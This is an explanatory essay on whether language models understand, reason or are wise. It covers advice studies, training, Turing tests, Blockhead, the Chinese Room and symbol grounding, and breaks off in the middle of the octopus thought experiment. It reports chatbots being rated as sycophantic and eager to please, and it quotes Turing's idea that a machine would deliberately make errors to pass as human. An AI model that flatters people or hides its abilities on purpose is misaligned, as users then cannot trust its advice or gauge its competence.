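# Can AI simulate wisdom or reason without possessing them? Understanding and intentionality in language models

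## What is the difference between having understanding and only appearing to have it?

Language models are computer programs that write text in response to text. People ask them for advice, have them check arguments, and give them problems in mathematics, law and medicine, and their answers read like those of a knowledgeable person. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models understand any of it. The debate predates language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with Descartes, who granted that someone might build a speaking machine but thought it inconceivable that it could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. Machines now do roughly that, so the debate has shifted to what understanding, if any, their answers reflect.

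An ordinary piece of advice illustrates the dispute. A 31-year-old man asked an online self-discipline forum how to fix his life. He had no job and hardly any friends, was living on savings, and had elderly parents. But he was in decent physical shape and wanted to make a difference to people. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave his post to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The reply praised him for reaching out and called his fitness and savings "a solid foundation to build on". It then listed five steps: set small goals, look into personal training or nutrition, keep a daily routine, get back in touch with old friends, and consider a therapist. The forum's favourite answer was one line suggesting he become a fitness instructor.

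Kumar and colleagues had 161 people in advice-giving jobs (teachers, counsellors, personal trainers, human resources staff) judge replies to 50 such posts without knowing which were machine-written. The raters put GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, above the most upvoted human answers, and by a wider margin when asked to consider the poster's next few months. They often guessed correctly which replies were artificial and preferred them anyway. They also rated GPT-4o as more eager to please. These ratings measure how the advice read to outsiders, and nobody followed the posters to find out whether their lives improved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did after the conversations. Participants found chatbot advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, and more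 sycophantic (readier to flatter), but then donated no differently from people who had received no advice.

Some people see chatbots as more than a source of useful tips. The biologist Richard Dawkins showed Claude a novel in progress and found in its response "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he pronounced it conscious. Claude's developer, Anthropic, aims to make it "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", according to the constitution quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution*. Others think these systems only sound wise. James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, suggests that Dawkins has "gone a bit mad". In an encyclical quoted in Michigan Public's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026), Pope Leo grants that machine advice can be helpful but holds that these systems "do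 not understand what they produce", because they lack the life of choices, mistakes and forgiveness in which people grow wise.

The reply to the 31-year-old gives some support both to the view that the model understood him and to the view that it only appeared to. The model picked out the one asset he might make a living from. But it also told him to text his old friends, when he had just written that people were fed up with him, and most of its five steps would suit almost anybody. Knowing how the model was made helps more than rereading the reply, which will not settle the question.

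### How developers build a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Developers start with a useless network and adjust its weights through training rather than setting them by hand.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words; *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "To be or not to", a good network puts most of the probability on "be". An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this across a collection that may contain trillions of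 words. Inside the network, each token is represented by a list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then stop reflecting the animal if "baseball" came earlier. To write, the network picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text as its next input.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of requests with good responses, have people rank its answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses that these adjustments alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is a mistake to picture a neutral core with a polite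 filter on top. In recent years developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. Models that do this perform better on logic problems.

Then somebody puts the model to use, with instructions of their own. Kumar and colleagues had told GPT-4o to act as "an empathetic, knowledgeable mentor", so at least some of the warmth in the reply was there by request. (They had also told it to avoid bullet points. It numbered them instead.)

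Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that language models lack understanding because they only predict the next word. They find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which fits the model for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, but humans can also do algebra. Suppose the training text contains thousands of sentences about how far a stone falls in a given number of seconds. A network could lower its prediction error by storing the figures or by learning to calculate distance from time. The objective rewards both, so researchers have to examine the trained network to learn which one happened.

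Lin accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but denies that one can infer much from it about what a whole system can do. Researchers connected a model called Codex to genetics databases. Every step was still next-token prediction, but the combination scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

A model's training history still matters. Millière and Buckner point out that plausible chess moves are less impressive from a model that has processed thousands of recorded games. Mathematicians can also prove that this kind of network cannot perform some computations unless someone modifies it or changes how it runs. Naming the fallacy rebuts one quick argument that no model could reason or understand, but it doesn't show that any model does.

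### Aboutness, understanding, reasoning and wisdom

Much of the quarrel about the advice runs together things that can come apart.

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a sentence can be about the weather. The term does not mean doing things on purpose. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which something has by itself, from derived intentionality, which it has only because someone interprets it. For example, ink on a page can be about the weather only because readers interpret it that way.

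Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The philosopher James Woodward ties it to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has memorised that the tide comes in twice a day knows a fact about tides, but begins to understand them when they can also say what would happen to the tides if the Moon were nearer. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and accounts differ on what else it requires.

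Reasoning is drawing a conclusion from claims because they support it. The kind of wisdom relevant to judging advice is mainly practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. It is good judgement about what to do in particular circumstances, with the aim of living well.

Being about something, understanding it, reasoning about it and judging well are different things. A sentence in a physics book is about falling bodies but understands nothing. Someone told that all blickets are daxes and that this is a blicket can soundly conclude that this is a dax, while understanding almost nothing about either. A doctor can understand addiction thoroughly, reason about it without error, and still wreck a household with bad decisions. Some people give excellent counsel to the bereaved but could not explain why it is excellent. So a result that settles one of these questions for a language model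 may leave the others open. A correct proof, for example, is good evidence about a model's reasoning but says very little about whether it judged well about an unemployed man of 31.

### Performance and competence

A system's performance on a test can differ from its competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. It may pass without having that ability or fail despite having it. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test from child psychology that illustrates both problems. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the question is what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, passed tests like this one. Then the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the details, for instance by making the bag transparent so that anyone could see the popcorn. On many such variants, the model still answered as if the label had fooled the person, so its earlier success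 had not shown that it could track beliefs. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors went away when the text spelled out what the change implied, in this case that a person can see into a transparent bag. Some of the failures therefore came from a gap in what the models had learned about bags, and were poor evidence that they could not track beliefs.

Examiners rarely have to worry much about whether a person only appears to understand. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. A law graduate with that score very probably has the knowledge and habits of mind that the exam was designed to test, along with some experience of the law. A machine with the same score lacks that experience and may be unable to apply its knowledge to cases unlike those in the exam.

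### Two programs that predict how far things fall

Chen and colleagues bring the problem down to a pair of imaginary programs. Each receives a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. The first, LOOK-UP, has a stored table of observations, so much after one second, so much after two, and reads off the entry. The second, EQUATION, calculates

d = ½ × g × t²

where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second at the Earth's surface. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres, for three seconds 44.1. The formula ignores the drag of the air, which the observations in the table include, and so it can be the less accurate of the two wherever the table has an entry. On one and the same test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76.

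Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all the facts above but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling bodies better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, because Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about. More test questions would not settle the disagreement, because the two scientists differ over whether performance is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

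Such disputes involve four kinds of requirement. Two are rival accounts of what understanding is, and the other two are conditions that someone might add to either.

Dr Decode holds that understanding depends on having the right **inner model**. EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains a column of figures. The difference shows when someone asks Woodward's kind of question. Put the Moon's gravity, about 1.6, in place of *g*, and EQUATION gives the distances for the Moon, while LOOK-UP would need new measurements made there. But it is hard to say which inner features count, or to establish that a complicated system has them. The features must also guide what the system does. Few people would say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain. EQUATION's inner model is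 also, strictly speaking, false, because it describes a world without air. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some point out that scientists understand a great deal by using frictionless planes and other fictions. Others reply that the help comes from whatever is accurate in the fiction.

Dr Benchmark cares about **ability**, meaning what the system can do. This standard need not favour LOOK-UP, because the scientist can choose harder tests. Given a time of two and a half seconds, which is missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. A programmer could make LOOK-UP average the neighbouring entries. If those entries matched the formula, the result would be about 31.9 metres, which is close, but the method fails past the last row, where there is no later entry to average. Millière and Buckner describe a similar worry about language models.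 The models are not look-up tables, because although they memorise some passages word for word, their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that they do well close to their training examples and unreliably far from them, which experiments can test. But experiments alone can't determine how general an ability to infer from a run of successes. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, we still have to decide whether it understands falling objects in general or only falling objects in a vacuum. Developers make this inference even harder when they optimise a system for the test meant to measure its ability.

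A third requirement concerns **causal history**. Suppose that an AI therapist has had long conversations with a patient called Alex. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never dealt with her. Many people would say that it understands Alex but not Alex B., even though the difference lies only in the system's past and not in its present workings or abilities. On this requirement, LOOK-UP has an advantage if its entries are real measurements, because they connect it directly to actual objects falling through air, whereas a programmer may have copied EQUATION's formula from a textbook. But the formula also derives from somebody's measurements, and LOOK-UP's connection covers only the drops in its table.

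The last possible requirement is **conscious experience**. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, not that she misuses the word. This requirement does not help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since nobody supposes that either feels anything. It is more plausible when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, such as grief. The usual objection is that the feeling of understanding is a bad guide even in people, who often feel they understand things they don't. Chen and colleagues suggest a more modest role for experience. It might be the only way to acquire a good inner model of love, without being part of the resulting understanding.

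On balance, EQUATION has the stronger claim to understanding falling bodies if that means understanding the law that governs them, because both the inner model and the harder tests of ability favour it. LOOK-UP also has a reasonable claim if it means understanding how far these particular objects drop in this particular air.

### Which system, and understanding of what?

Chen and colleagues therefore ask that every such question take the form "Does S understand T?", with both S and T specified. "Do language models understand language?" leaves both unspecified. T could be English grammar or the meanings of words. S could be the whole class of models, one trained model such as GPT-4o, that model with a search engine attached, or the model and its user together.

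The answer can depend on which system is being assessed. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same model and cases, the doctor and GPT-4 assessed each case separately before GPT-4 wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors working this way scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for those with conventional resources. Anyone who asks whether "AI" understands diagnosis therefore has to say which of these arrangements they mean.

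In the case of the 31-year-old, S was GPT-4o with a page of instructions, and its only information about him was a post of fewer than 200 words. If T is common advice about habits and routines, the raters' verdict supports the claim that S understands it, at least for those who take understanding to be an ability. If T is the man himself, the verdict is much weaker evidence, because the raters had never met him either and the reply would have suited many other people equally well.

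## Could a machine give all the right answers and understand nothing?

The people who rated GPT-4o's advice saw only its text. Some philosophers have thought that text can be enough to reveal a mind, as long as the examiner can ask anything. Descartes gave an argument for this in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He allowed that a craftsman might build a machine that spoke a few words when touched, asking what you wanted if you pressed it in one place and crying out in pain if you pressed it in another. But he argued that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does. In practice, no machine could have enough arrangements to respond to everything people might say to it. On this argument, anything that could hold an open conversation would have to have reason.

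### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her correctly. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most researchers now use, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

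Turing wanted questions on almost any subject, and his examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The machine takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and lose the game because of it, but he was interested in machines that succeed.

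Professor Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture, which Turing quotes, that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, and rather than argue about it we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Teachers use such examinations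 to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing thought Jefferson would accept the result.

Turing's reply shows that Jefferson was asking machines for a kind of proof that nobody asks of people. But we may follow the polite convention that other people think partly because they have brains and childhoods like ours, and not only because of how they talk. Conversation could also be good evidence of thought without being what thought consists of.

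### What happened when people played the game

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not the test's pass mark, though writers often treat it as one. The same paper describes an easier version of the game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a single partner, human or machine. They recognised machine partners 60 per cent of the time.

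With only one partner, a player has to compare the machine with a general idea of what people are like. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) restored the direct comparison between a person and a machine. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people paid to take part online. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Some machines got only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background such as recent news. Others also got the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the interrogators, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. They later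 repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fifteen-minute limit, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. At 50 per cent, the interrogators did no better than chance.

| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
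| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The models passed when given the persona but did much worse without it. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed with. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment suggests that this has changed. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. They ran the game in Finnish, with no time limit, and had predicted that the model would fail. The judges'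 final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, with 3 undecided. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the model from the human, but any such ability was not large.

It is less clear what the winners were good at. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of conversations and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They often took a witness's ignorance as a sign of being human, and some judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than about half of its real rivals. The Finnish results cast some doubt on this. Judges who relied on style, such as colloquial spelling, did clearly worse than chance, so style alone can mislead people quite badly.

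Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a witness seems, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. That looks right, since the real people lost almost three quarters of their games against GPT-4.5, and nobody would infer that they understood less than it did. Turing's examination on the sonnet, in which the examiner keeps asking why the writer chose one word and not another, would test understanding better than most of these conversations did. But according to an old argument, even a perfect score on that examination would not prove that the machine understood anything.

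### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block made this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Imagine that programmers with unlimited time write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour and store them all in a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that remark and types the next line. When the judge writes again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. Because it matches the whole exchange and not just the latest remark, it can answer "What did I ask you a minute ago?" It would also easily answer the questions about summer and winter days. Yet it only searches a list. Any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers, and Block thought the machine itself had about as much as a toaster.

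Turing had considered a simpler device of the same kind as Blockhead. He took Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on, and he thought sustained questioning would rule such devices out. Block in effect replied by adding recordings until there was one for every question.

How many would that take? Suppose that the speakers use 10,000 different words and that their whole exchange is 100 words long, less than a minute of talk. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 10,000 words, so the number of possible strings is

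10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even with one string stored on every atom, the table would fill 10³²⁰ universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave many of them out. They also need only one good reply to each remark, so the machine's own words don't multiply the possibilities. But they can't stop the judge from typing gibberish, and Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who hit random keys or used nonsense words were among the most accurate. If the judge supplies half of the 100 words, the table must still cover 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, different inputs.

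So nobody will ever build a Blockhead that can hold a conversation of any real length. Block's argument partly survives this, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the disposition to give sensible replies, whatever is going on inside. One coherent counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could build it. Philosophers who distrust intuitions about machines larger than the universe could amend the definition to require that the replies come from a reasonable amount of storage. That would exclude Blockhead, but it would also concede Block's point that intelligence depends partly on what is inside the machine.

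The argument gives much less reason to doubt a real machine that does well. No table could be big enough to handle long, unrestricted questioning, so any machine that copes with it must compute its replies from something far smaller. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, or about 4 × 10¹¹, a tiny fraction of 10²⁰⁰. The evidence that Millière and Buckner cite, on the limits of what models memorise and the new text they produce, also supports this conclusion. Descartes was right about machines that need a separate arrangement for every reply, but he did not consider a machine that uses the same limited set of parts to compute an unlimited number of replies.

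### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a machine could compute its replies, rather than look them up, and still not understand. He was arguing against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands. Programs of the time could answer questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a good program would answer that he didn't, and some researchers held that such a program understood the story.

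Turing had explained digital computers by describing a clerk who follows a book of rules. Searle imagined himself in the clerk's place, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass in sheets covered with Chinese characters. A rule book in English tells him which shapes to copy out in response to which, and he passes the results back. He doesn't know that the sheets coming in are questions, or that the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also gets questions in English, which he answers in the normal way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

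In later writings he laid the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents. Someone who understands a word grasps what it is about.
3. Handling symbols according to their shape is not enough, by itself, to give anyone a grasp of what they are about.

*Conclusion:* running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

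The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the room is meant to support by describing a man who does everything the program does and still understands no Chinese. The conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. Searle thought that brains are machines that understand because of their biological powers. He allowed that some other machine might have the same powers, but denied that a program could confer them.

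Searle presented the argument at several universities before he published it, and in his paper he answered the objections he heard there. The most common was that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the working in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

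This answer doesn't show that nothing in the man's head understands Chinese. A modern laptop can run an exact imitation of an old games console, which plays games that the laptop's own operating system can't. In the same way, the man's head might contain a process that understands Chinese though the man does not. Searle found the idea absurd. He said the part of the man that deals with English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that assumes the Chinese part doesn't understand Chinese, which is the point in dispute. The systems reply therefore shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "the man doesn't understand", but it gives no reason to believe that the system does understand.

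Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see hamburgers and an arm to pick them up. Searle replied that this already gives up the claim that a program is enough, since it adds a connection with the world. He also thought it would make no difference. If he were inside the robot's head, some of the symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arm, but he wouldn't know which, and he would only be following rules. But this reply again considers only what the clerk understands. If hamburgers cause a certain symbol to appear, and the symbol steers the arm towards hamburgers, then perhaps the symbol is about hamburgers even if the clerk doesn't know it. Philosophers call the question of how symbols come to be about things the symbol grounding problem, and it is more pressing for a machine that has learned only from text.

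Suppose instead that the program copies the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron, as that person reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a valve for every connection in the brain. He follows rules for which valves to open, and the Chinese answer eventually comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to produce mental states. The argument is least convincing here, because a real brain, described at the same scale, consists of chemicals crossing tiny gaps, and no single gap understands Chinese either. Searle's argument requires that something about neurons, beyond the pattern of their activity, makes understanding possible, and he left it to biology to find out what that is.

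The last objection is close to Turing's. It holds that we know other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that it can't be just the right program and the right output, because the man in the room has those. The distinction is fair, so this objection can't defeat him. But anyone assessing an actual machine needs to know what would count as evidence of understanding. Behaviour is some evidence, though weaker than it would be in a person, whose brain and upbringing we can take for granted.

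### Storms and sums

Searle also made his point by noting that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave them wet, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would then expect a simulation of understanding to understand. A computer can simulate a thing by modelling how it behaves, but duplicating it requires something with the same causal powers.

A simulated storm is not a storm, but some simulations do the same thing as the original, and a simulated computer does compute. A phone app that imitates the workings of a pocket calculator gives you the right total, and a program that simulates a chess player plays chess and can beat you. Turing relied on a more general fact: a digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other machine that moves through distinct states by fixed rules, and no interrogator could distinguish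 the two by their answers.

Simulating a storm makes nothing wet because wetness requires water, but simulating addition produces a real sum because addition requires only the right relation between its inputs and output. Understanding could be like either. If it is the ability to say what would follow if things were different, it seems more like addition, since the imaginary program that calculates how far things fall would still give 19.6 metres for two seconds if it ran inside a simulation of another computer. If understanding requires some special product of living brains, it is more like wetness.

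Searle did not accept the calculator as a counterexample. He would say that a calculator lights up shapes, which are numbers only to the people who read them. The shapes have derived intentionality but no original intentionality. He may be right, but his answer depends on his third premise, that formal operations can't give symbols a meaning of their own. The storm therefore illustrates his view without adding independent support for it.

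### From rule books to trained networks

In 1980 most AI programs followed rules that people had written by hand. Neural networks have no such rule book, and some of their advocates argued that the Chinese Room did not apply to them. Searle responded in a 1990 article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, by imagining a Chinese gym, where a hall full of people act as the network's units and pass signals to one another according to instructions. Together they produce perfect Chinese answers, but none of them understands Chinese. He added that an ordinary computer can run any such network one step at a time, so the man in the original room could do the job alone.

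Searle's first premise, that a program is purely formal, holds for a trained language model as much as for a rule book. Producing one token with LLaMa-3.1-405B takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 810 billion steps of arithmetic. The clerk in Searle's room could do them without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. At one step a second, without sleep, each token would take him nearly 26,000 years. That figure ought to make us less confident about what we seem to see when we picture the room, because we imagine a man leafing through a book for an afternoon.

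The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pressed this point in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which appeared alongside Searle's article. They described someone in the nineteenth century who wants to refute James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. According to the theory he is producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so he concludes that such waves can't be enough for light. He is moving the magnet far too slowly to make waves that anyone could see. The Churchlands thought Searle had made the same mistake by looking at a process slowed down too much to recognize, seeing no understanding in it, and concluding that there was none. They also calculated that copying a brain in Searle's gym would take about 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. And they pointed out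 that no neuron in an English speaker's head speaks English.

Searle answered that physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause light, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers of their own except to trigger the next step of the program. This difference is real, so the Churchlands' story can't show that a program ever would produce understanding. But the story does weaken the room as evidence that a program never could, which leaves the third premise without its main support. Rather than defend Turing, the Churchlands agreed with Searle that good answers are not enough and that it matters how a machine arrives at them. They thought a network of the right kind might arrive at them in the right way.

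In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the writer Robert Wright argues that language models have refuted the Chinese Room argument. Searle held that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they handle the forms of symbols and never their meanings. Wright replies that training gives a model a map of meanings. In his simplified example, the map places animals by numerical scores for deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with related meanings end up close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". The model uses this map to produce its answers, and nothing in Searle's rule book corresponds to it.

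I doubt that Searle would have been much troubled by the map alone. 

The clerk could look up (8, 3) and do arithmetic on it without learning that it had to do with snakes. The labels "deadly" and "fast" are there for Wright's readers, and the network has only the numbers. Wright anticipates this objection and points to models that also process images. Such a model will name an apple in view of a phone's camera and suggest a dessert. This is the robot reply in a commercial product. It has the same strengths as before, and Searle's answer to it is the same. Wright also defines understanding as processing information in ways functionally comparable to what human brains do when people understand. Anyone who accepts that definition has already rejected the third premise.

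Training does raise a problem for Searle's claim that whatever meaning a computer seems to have really belongs to its programmers and users, because no programmer wrote the map inside a language model. Searle could still trace the meaning back to the millions of people who wrote the training text, but that would be a different argument from the one he made. The Chinese room is also less persuasive if the rule book is more than a list of which symbols go together. If the rules must capture how tigers differ from scorpions in order to work, they may contain some of what understanding requires, on the view that understanding means having the right inner model. Researchers can investigate whether real language models contain such structures and use them.

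### Does understanding need consciousness?

Much of the room's persuasive power comes from imagining being the man, staring at squiggles that mean nothing to him. This suggests that what he lacks is an experience. Wright observes that Searle's 1980 paper discusses intentionality and doesn't mention consciousness. But in 2010 Searle said the argument had shown that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". In between, he had come to hold that an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. On that view, a machine that could never have experiences could not mean anything by its words.

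Ordinary usage doesn't clearly support such a strict requirement. A Chinese speaker in dreamless sleep still understands Chinese, meaning that she will follow what you say when she wakes. Searle's condition allows for this, because her knowledge can become conscious. But it is hard to see what the possibility of conscious experience adds to her knowledge of what the words mean, beyond the abilities she will show once awake.

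The case is stronger for subjects that we have to picture. Chen and colleagues give the example of the Sun, which has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. Someone who knows the figure may still grasp it much better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Some philosophers think that consciously imagining such things is essential to a kind of understanding, perhaps one that beings without consciousness can never have. A program with no experiences could take the cube root of 1,300,000, find that the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and choose the ball and peppercorn for a school lesson. It could also work out how large the ball would have to be if a pea replaced the peppercorn. But it would not experience the comparison as the pupils do. The program may not need that experience if it only helps people reach such answers, but if it is part of what the pupils come to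 understand, the program cannot gain that part by calculating correctly.

The first description seems more plausible for the laws of falling bodies or the grammar of Chinese, but not for grief, which a good adviser often needs to understand. Including experience in the definition also creates a practical difficulty, since there is no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. Wright thinks we may never know, and prefers a definition that researchers can apply without knowing. That is a sensible reason to study the other components of understanding first, but it doesn't show that experience isn't one of them.

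## Can words learned only from text be about the world?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the paper that gave the problem its name, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone with no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every word the learner looks up leads only to more Chinese words. They may learn perfectly which characters go with which, but they never connect any of them to a horse or a river. Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

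Harnad's own answer was to connect some words to the senses. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse", and would recognise one at the zoo. The learner can then understand other words through definitions that build on those connected to the senses. Harnad's research group later asked how large that starting vocabulary has to be, in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008).

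A language model trained only on text seems to have no starting vocabulary. Its training text is much larger than a dictionary, and training gives it the numerical map of meanings that Wright described, but the map still relates words only to other words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that such a model only appears to be stuck in "a carousel of numbers".

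### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the case against language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for "natural language understanding". Two English speakers live alone on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it listens until it can predict very well how each person will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself, imitating the other.

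Small talk goes well. Then one castaway sends the other plans for a catapult that throws coconuts, and asks how it turns out. The octopus knows which signals tend to accompany "coconut" and "rope" but doesn't know what either one is, so the best it can do is reply with something like "great idea". Later, a bear chases the same castaway, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to offer.

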